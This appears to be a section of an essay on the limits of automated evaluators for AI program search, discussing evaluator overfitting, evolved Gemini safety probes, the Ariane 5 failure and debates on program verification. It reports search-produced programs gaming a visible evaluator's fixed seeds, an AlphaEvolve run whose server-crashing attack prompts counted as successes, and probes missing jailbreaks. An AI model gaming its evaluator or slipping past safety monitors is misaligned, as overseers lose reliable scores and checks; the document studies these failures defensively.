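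One defense is to score two properties that are easy to fake separately but hard to fake together. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, had an AI agent write routines that a compiler uses to infer facts about a number's bits before a program runs. Such a routine is sound if it never infers anything false, and precise if it infers as much as possible. A routine that infers nothing is sound, and one that infers facts without justification can appear very precise. With tools to check both properties, the agent produced better routines than Regehr had seen in existing compilers. Regehr left the size of the code unchecked, and some of the routines were large.

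### Hiding the evaluator

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that measured what happens when the generator can read the evaluator's source code. In the task, programs remove noise from a signal, and the evaluator scores each program on five fixed signals. The experiment tested CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents, and the team's own system, EvoTrias. Each had three runs with the source visible and three with it hidden.

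The team then tested the final programs on 25 new signals from the same five families and on 20 signals that included new families and other kinds of noise. Each cell shows the average score first with the source hidden, then with it visible.

| System | Original signals | New signals, same families | Broader set of signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.664 → 0.793 | 0.646 → 0.750 | 0.639 → 0.705 |
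| CORAL, four agents | 0.708 → 0.789 | 0.716 → 0.756 | 0.731 → 0.711 |
| EvoTrias | 0.733 → 0.803 | 0.732 → 0.745 | 0.741 → 0.721 |

Seeing the source raised all three systems' original scores, by 0.093 on average. It also raised their scores on new signals from the same families, and it raised one-agent CORAL's score on the broader set. The source contains the exact scoring rule as well as the five test signals, so reading it can lead to a better program. The other two systems each scored 0.020 lower on the broader set with the source visible, but that difference could be chance with only three runs per setting.

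The stronger result is that the original score better predicted performance on the broader set when the source was hidden. Scores fell by 0.078 to 0.089 from the original signals to the broader set when the source was visible, but changed by at most 0.025 in either direction when it was hidden. One program from a run with the source visible sorted each signal into one of the five families and applied settings tuned to the evaluator's fixed random seeds. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the broader set.

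Hiding the scoring code made less than 1% difference on a second task, packing 26 circles into a square. That task has only one case, so there is nothing to overfit. Hiding the code should matter more when a few test cases stand in for many later ones, as they do for most software.

A hidden evaluator is still weaker than a held-back check, because its scores determine which programs survive. Over enough rounds, a search can adapt to hidden test cases through the scores alone.

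### Evolved probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from a simple attention-based probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and scored each by its errors on validation data. The team then tested the result on data that the search had not used.

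The final design had a weighted error of 2.53% on the test data, compared with 3.53% for a standard attention-based probe. But the gain was smaller than the team had expected from the validation scores. Training the same design from a different random starting point changes its score, and the team believes the search was partly selecting designs that had lucky starts. They reduced the problem by training each design several times.

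The search score left out two kinds of prompt, and the evolved probe did worse than the standard one on both. It missed 11.3% of a set of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), while the standard probe missed 2.4%. It also wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts, while the standard probe flagged none. The standard probe avoided those false alarms because it flagged almost nothing in long prompts. It missed 88% of the attacks there, while the evolved probe missed only 5%. The higher miss rate on jailbreaks is more concerning, though one comparison can't show that leaving jailbreaks out of the score caused it.

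Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking extra measures that the search does not optimize. They also recommend starting with a small run, finding out why those measures lag behind the score, and fixing the evaluator before a larger search. In a related project, AlphaEvolve wrote attack prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. The team changed the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure.

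### What wider evaluation costs

The most obvious drawback of widening an evaluator is the extra time it takes. Google suggests keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes. At that length, evaluating 2,500 candidates takes about 417 hours of computing, which many machines can share. At RESOLVE's median of 143 minutes per GPU kernel, proving every candidate would add nearly 6,000 hours, while proving only the ten best would add about 24. But if slow checks run only on the ten best, their results can't guide the search, and all ten may fail.

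False alarms do more harm during a search than after it. Someone can object when a reviewer wrongly rejects a finished program, but a gate that wrongly rejects a candidate removes it from the pool of parents, along with any programs that might have descended from it. The search then moves toward programs that don't trigger the alarm, whether or not they are better.

Adding objectives also makes selection less effective. Many systems keep a program unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Among 100 programs with independent random scores, about 5 survive this rule with two measures, 44 with five and 94 with ten. Google recommends using three to five measures and combining or dropping the rest. To combine measures, someone has to choose weights, such as how much speed a megabyte of memory is worth. Moving a property into a gate removes the need to weight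 it.

Checks also need maintenance, because an error in a check changes the problem the search is solving. Wang and colleagues found and corrected typos in the evaluation function that AlphaEvolve's developers had published for one mathematical problem, so their scores on that problem are no longer comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

Even a small tolerance can affect a ranking. For the circle-packing problem, an open-source version of the evaluator lets circles overlap by up to 0.000001. To remove any benefit from this, Wang and colleagues shrank the radius of each of the 26 circles by that amount, which lowered the sum of the radii by 0.000026. Their result still beat AlphaEvolve's. Before this change, it had beaten the result from another system, ShinkaEvolve, by only 0.00000025, about a hundredth of the amount subtracted. A ranking that close means little unless both results are checked in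 exactly the same way.

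## What no evaluator can establish about later use

However many checks an evaluator includes, it gives its verdict before anyone relies on the artifact. That limit can be set out as an argument:

1. A verdict covers only the properties that the evaluator checks, under assumptions about matters such as inputs and hardware.
2. Nothing inside the evaluator shows that its list of properties is complete.
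3. Whether an artifact does harm depends on its surroundings, which can change after acceptance.
4. Therefore, a pass does not establish that later use will be safe.

Accepted artifacts may well be safe, and a pass can be good evidence that they are. But an artifact can pass and still cause a disaster, as the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 illustrates.

### Ariane 5's first flight

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software reused from Ariane 4.

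The rocket carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. They failed in this order:

1. The software in each unit calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this number from 64-bit floating point to a 16-bit integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767.
2. About 37 seconds after ignition, the number grew too large for the standby unit to convert. The software raised an error and shut down the unit's processor, as its specification required.
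3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the air tore it apart.

The number had no use in flight. It came from a routine that aligns the guidance unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for a while after lift-off so that after a late pause in the countdown, the crew would not have to repeat an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but engineers kept it so the two rockets would have the same software.

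The conversion was safe on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. With invented figures for illustration, a value that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 might reach 50,000 on Ariane 5, well beyond the conversion's limit.

### What a better evaluator would have had to know

Engineers had already noticed that this conversion could fail. They identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Protecting all seven would have used more processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80%.

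The Board found no evidence that anyone had compared the unprotected variables with trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification.

Simulated Ariane 4 flights would have missed the fault, no matter how many were run. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, a ground test could have exposed it by feeding the guidance unit simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Engineers simulated complete Ariane 5 flights, but with software stand-ins for the guidance units. They dropped a plan to include the real units in 1992, partly because they considered the units fully tested already. After the accident, a simulation with the real guidance software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

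A better evaluator could have caught the fault, but only if its designers had given it the new trajectory. The case shows that code that is safe in one rocket can destroy another, and that a test built from a specification leaves out whatever the specification leaves out. It does not show that there are dangers no evaluator could detect, because the designers knew the trajectory.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, makes the point more generally in her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014): "Safety is a system property, not a component property". She thinks technical failures rarely come from one faulty component and usually involve unintended interactions among several.

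Ariane 5 fits this description. Both guidance units worked and followed their specification. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense for a random hardware failure, because the other unit can take over, but not for a software error that both units share. Nobody can see this problem by examining one unit alone. Component checks still help, since protecting the seven conversions would have prevented this error on any trajectory.

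### A moonrise and a refrigerator

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The officials assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses this false alarm to explain what a proof about a program leaves open. Designers write both the specification and the program in terms of a simplified model of the world. A proof establishes that the two agree, which Smith calls "relative consistency", but not that the model fits the world. If the warning system's model had no moon in it, a program proved to meet its specification could have raised the same alarm. A simulation has the same weakness because its inputs also come from a model.

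Smith shows how hard it is to specify everything that matters. Suppose a program must split a number *C* into factors *A* and *B*, and the specification requires only that *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, the program may return 1 and 14. Someone who sees this unwanted answer can change the specification to forbid 1, but the program may then return −1 and −14, which calls for another correction.

Another example is a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 °C, use at most 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. A refrigerator that flings objects across the room when the door opens could meet these terms, and a good one could fail to meet them if its owner put a running toaster inside. The contract depends on common sense about both the product and its use.

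A human supplier would apply that common sense without being asked. Smith observed in 1985 that computer programs had none. Language models now supply many requirements that their instructions omit, but a search that selects only for the listed properties can lose the others without penalty.

Smith excepts mathematics from the premise that the list may be incomplete, because its subject is itself a world of abstract structures. The definition can cover everything that matters if the task is to find a graph with no short cycles. A matrix multiplication scheme can also be complete as a mathematical result, but still need further checks before it is used in a weather program. Whether a list is complete therefore depends on the intended use as well as the artifact.

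Smith's argument also doesn't establish how often a gap causes harm. Every model leaves out many details, most of them irrelevant. Measured failure rates, such as those for application code and patches, are better evidence of how often harm occurs than the fact that models are incomplete.

Smith notes that people usually trust a program because it has worked for a long time in the setting where they need it. That is often a good reason. Ariane 5's guidance software also had a good record, but it came from another rocket, and it probably made engineers more reluctant to change the code.

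### Fetzer and the computer scientists

The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. In *Program Verification* (1988), he argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs, which cause physical events in a machine. Knowing what a machine will do depends partly on experience, so he concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

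Ten computer scientists, including Leveson, sent an angry reply, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, arguing that researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs. They also pointed to work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had presented verification as conclusive. He objected to the belief that verification could guarantee performance, but did not consider it useless.

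The dispute was partly about a sentence that Hoare published in 1969. As Barwise (1989) quoted it in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that Hoare had written about executing the program "in any given environment", words that the quotation omitted.

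Barwise replied that "environment" could mean the real surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer's objection holds if it means the real surroundings. If it means a description, a proof is possible, but its value depends on how well the description fits the surroundings.

This seems the right way to settle the dispute. It treats verification as applied mathematics, like predicting a satellite's orbit, which can be very accurate without being certain. Barwise adds that computers are easier to model than most physical things, but their users and surroundings are much harder. The gap that worried Fetzer is real, as the overflow in Lean's runtime showed. But Ariane 5's guidance computers executed their code as written, and the mistake was an assumption about the flight.

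Three decades later, Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refuted the claim that verification is impossible. Every program, including one running on real hardware, meets a specification that is always true. The refutation is valid, but it also shows that a successful verification can mean very little when the specification places no requirements on the program.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which outputs, if any, it returns for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not rule out verifying particular programs, though people sometimes take it to mean that nobody can verify software.

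Sorting shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts every list. Given any program `m` and input `w`, someone could write this function:

```python
def candidate(items):
    m(w)                    # finishes or runs forever
    return sorted(items)
```

The function sorts every list if `m` finishes on `w`, and never returns if `m` runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether `m` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

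The theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program, such as insertion sort, is correct. An evaluator can also avoid the problem by accepting only programs that come with a proof, though it will then reject some correct programs. The theorem does not directly cover running time or timing leaks, because two programs that compute the same function can differ in both. Other proofs establish similar limits for many such properties.

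Rice's theorem adds little to the argument about later use. Even a checker that could decide every property of a program, which the theorem rules out, would test only the properties people chose to check. It could not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure unless someone had used it to check the software against the new trajectory.

### What 3,000 passes show

Testing supports a claim about probability. Suppose a program fails in a share *p* of its uses, and a tester draws *n* independent cases at random from real use. The chance that the program passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A program with a higher failure rate is less likely to pass all 3,000.

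If a program passes *n* tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 passes give an upper limit of about 0.1%. At that rate, a program that handles a million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion takes about 3 billion passes, or 95 years of testing at one test a second.

These figures hold only if the tests resemble later use. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind that the tests never include. The program could fail on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1% after 3,000 passes. No number of further tests of the same kind could bring that limit below 1%. Attackers look for inputs that fail, so a fault that ordinary users meet once in a million requests may occur every time an attacker wants it to.

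The calculation also assumes that the tests did not help select the program. A program that fails in 0.2% of cases has only a 0.25% chance of passing 3,000 tests. But if a search tries 1,000 such programs with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes is over 90%. The search would then keep a program whose failure rate is twice the supposed limit. Running 3,000 new tests on the final program after the search ends avoids this error.

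### Contracts, restrictions and monitoring

Engineers can respond to the argument without claiming that their list of properties is complete. They can write down the assumptions that safety depends on and make sure those assumptions stay true.

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, illustrates this with a program that controls airport landings. One specification relates its inputs to its outputs. For example, the program may clear an airplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Mathematics can settle whether the program meets it. Another specification is that the airplanes land safely, which also depends on working sensors and radios, obedient pilots, and the absence of airplanes outside the system. The two are connected by an implication:

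the program meets its input–output specification, and the assumptions about the world hold ⇒ the airplanes land safely.

Someone with a good enough theory of pilots and airplanes could prove this implication. The assumptions then form a *contract*, the conditions under which the program's guarantee holds. Airport staff can test the sensors and check whether pilots follow instructions without examining the program again.

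The Ariane board recommended much the same. It wanted stated operating limits for every mission-critical device, and it wanted reviewers to identify the code's implicit assumptions about the values it would receive. A contract for the guidance software could have required the velocity-related number to stay within the 16-bit range while the alignment routine ran. Anyone who compared that requirement with Ariane 5's trajectory could have found the conflict before launch.

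A contract helps only if people read it. The Ariane partners had agreed on the assumption behind the unprotected conversions, but the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers. Detecting a broken assumption in use is not enough either. Ariane 5's software detected the error, but its response caused the flight to fail. If the software had capped the converted number at 32,767 and carried on, the rocket would probably have survived this error, since nothing in flight needed the number.

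Restricting where and how an artifact runs means fewer assumptions have to hold. The board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment routine right after lift-off and, more generally, to run only the functions needed in flight. Users of generated code can similarly block its network access, cap its memory and refuse inputs larger than those in its tests. These limits rule out some legitimate uses, and they don't help once someone copies the code into a system without them.

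Monitoring can reveal a broken assumption after acceptance, and the operator can then withdraw the artifact. This works well if the failure is visible and there is time to react. A company can often return a website to its previous version within minutes, but Ariane 5 broke up about two seconds after its guidance failed. A timing leak may never produce a wrong output that monitoring could detect, and withdrawing the program does not make a stolen key secret again.

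People can also notice problems that the system's designers did not anticipate, as the officials did in 1960. Smith worried that automated missile launches would leave only seconds for such judgment.

Some software projects already combine these measures. According to Bhargavan, Cryspen reruns its proofs before accepting any change to its cryptographic code and requires every addition to document whether it is verified. Cryspen also asks anyone seriously concerned about side channels to contact it before using its libcrux library. This informal contract relies on users knowing which attacks they face.

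Even with these measures, a pass alone does not establish safe use, but a pass together with a contract that someone enforces can justify a particular use.

### Whether later checks make open-ended search safe

The same reasoning applies to the earlier defense of open-ended AI search, that people can check each product afterwards instead of predicting it. Novikov and colleagues' experience with AlphaEvolve supports this defense. Li also holds that AI results can have much stronger support when program tests or proof checkers can check them.

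But a result that passes such checks is not necessarily safe to use. Li warns against "claim drift", in which people replace a claim the evidence supports with a stronger one it does not support. Moving from "passed its tests" to "safe to deploy" would be an example. When the evidence falls short, Li recommends collecting more or narrowing the claim, for instance to the conditions the tests covered.

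Sheth, Wehner and colleagues object that a single check at deployment is not enough for systems this unpredictable. But unpredictability alone does not refute the defense, because an evaluator can test whether a function sorts without predicting which function the search will produce.

The designer of an evaluation function has to predict how it might fail, because it checks only the properties that someone has chosen. That prediction gets harder as artifacts become stranger. An engineer who expected an ordinary digital circuit would have had little reason to test whether unconnected cells mattered, as they did in Thompson's evolved circuit. Critics are therefore right that people need to keep revising the checks as the search produces new kinds of artifact.

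Ariane 5 shows that conventional engineering has the same problem, so this is not a reason to single out AI search. But search adds selection pressure, which can remove protections that the evaluator doesn't check for if they lower the score. It can also produce more artifacts than people have time to examine.

The claim that later checks make the products of search safe is strongest in pure mathematics, where the definition of success can cover everything the result will be used for. It is also reasonable for software that runs under enforced limits, fails visibly and is easy to replace. It is much weaker for circuits already built into chips and for code that handles secrets or faces attackers. Passing a test suite also doesn't establish that a patch suits a project, since the maintainers might still reject it.
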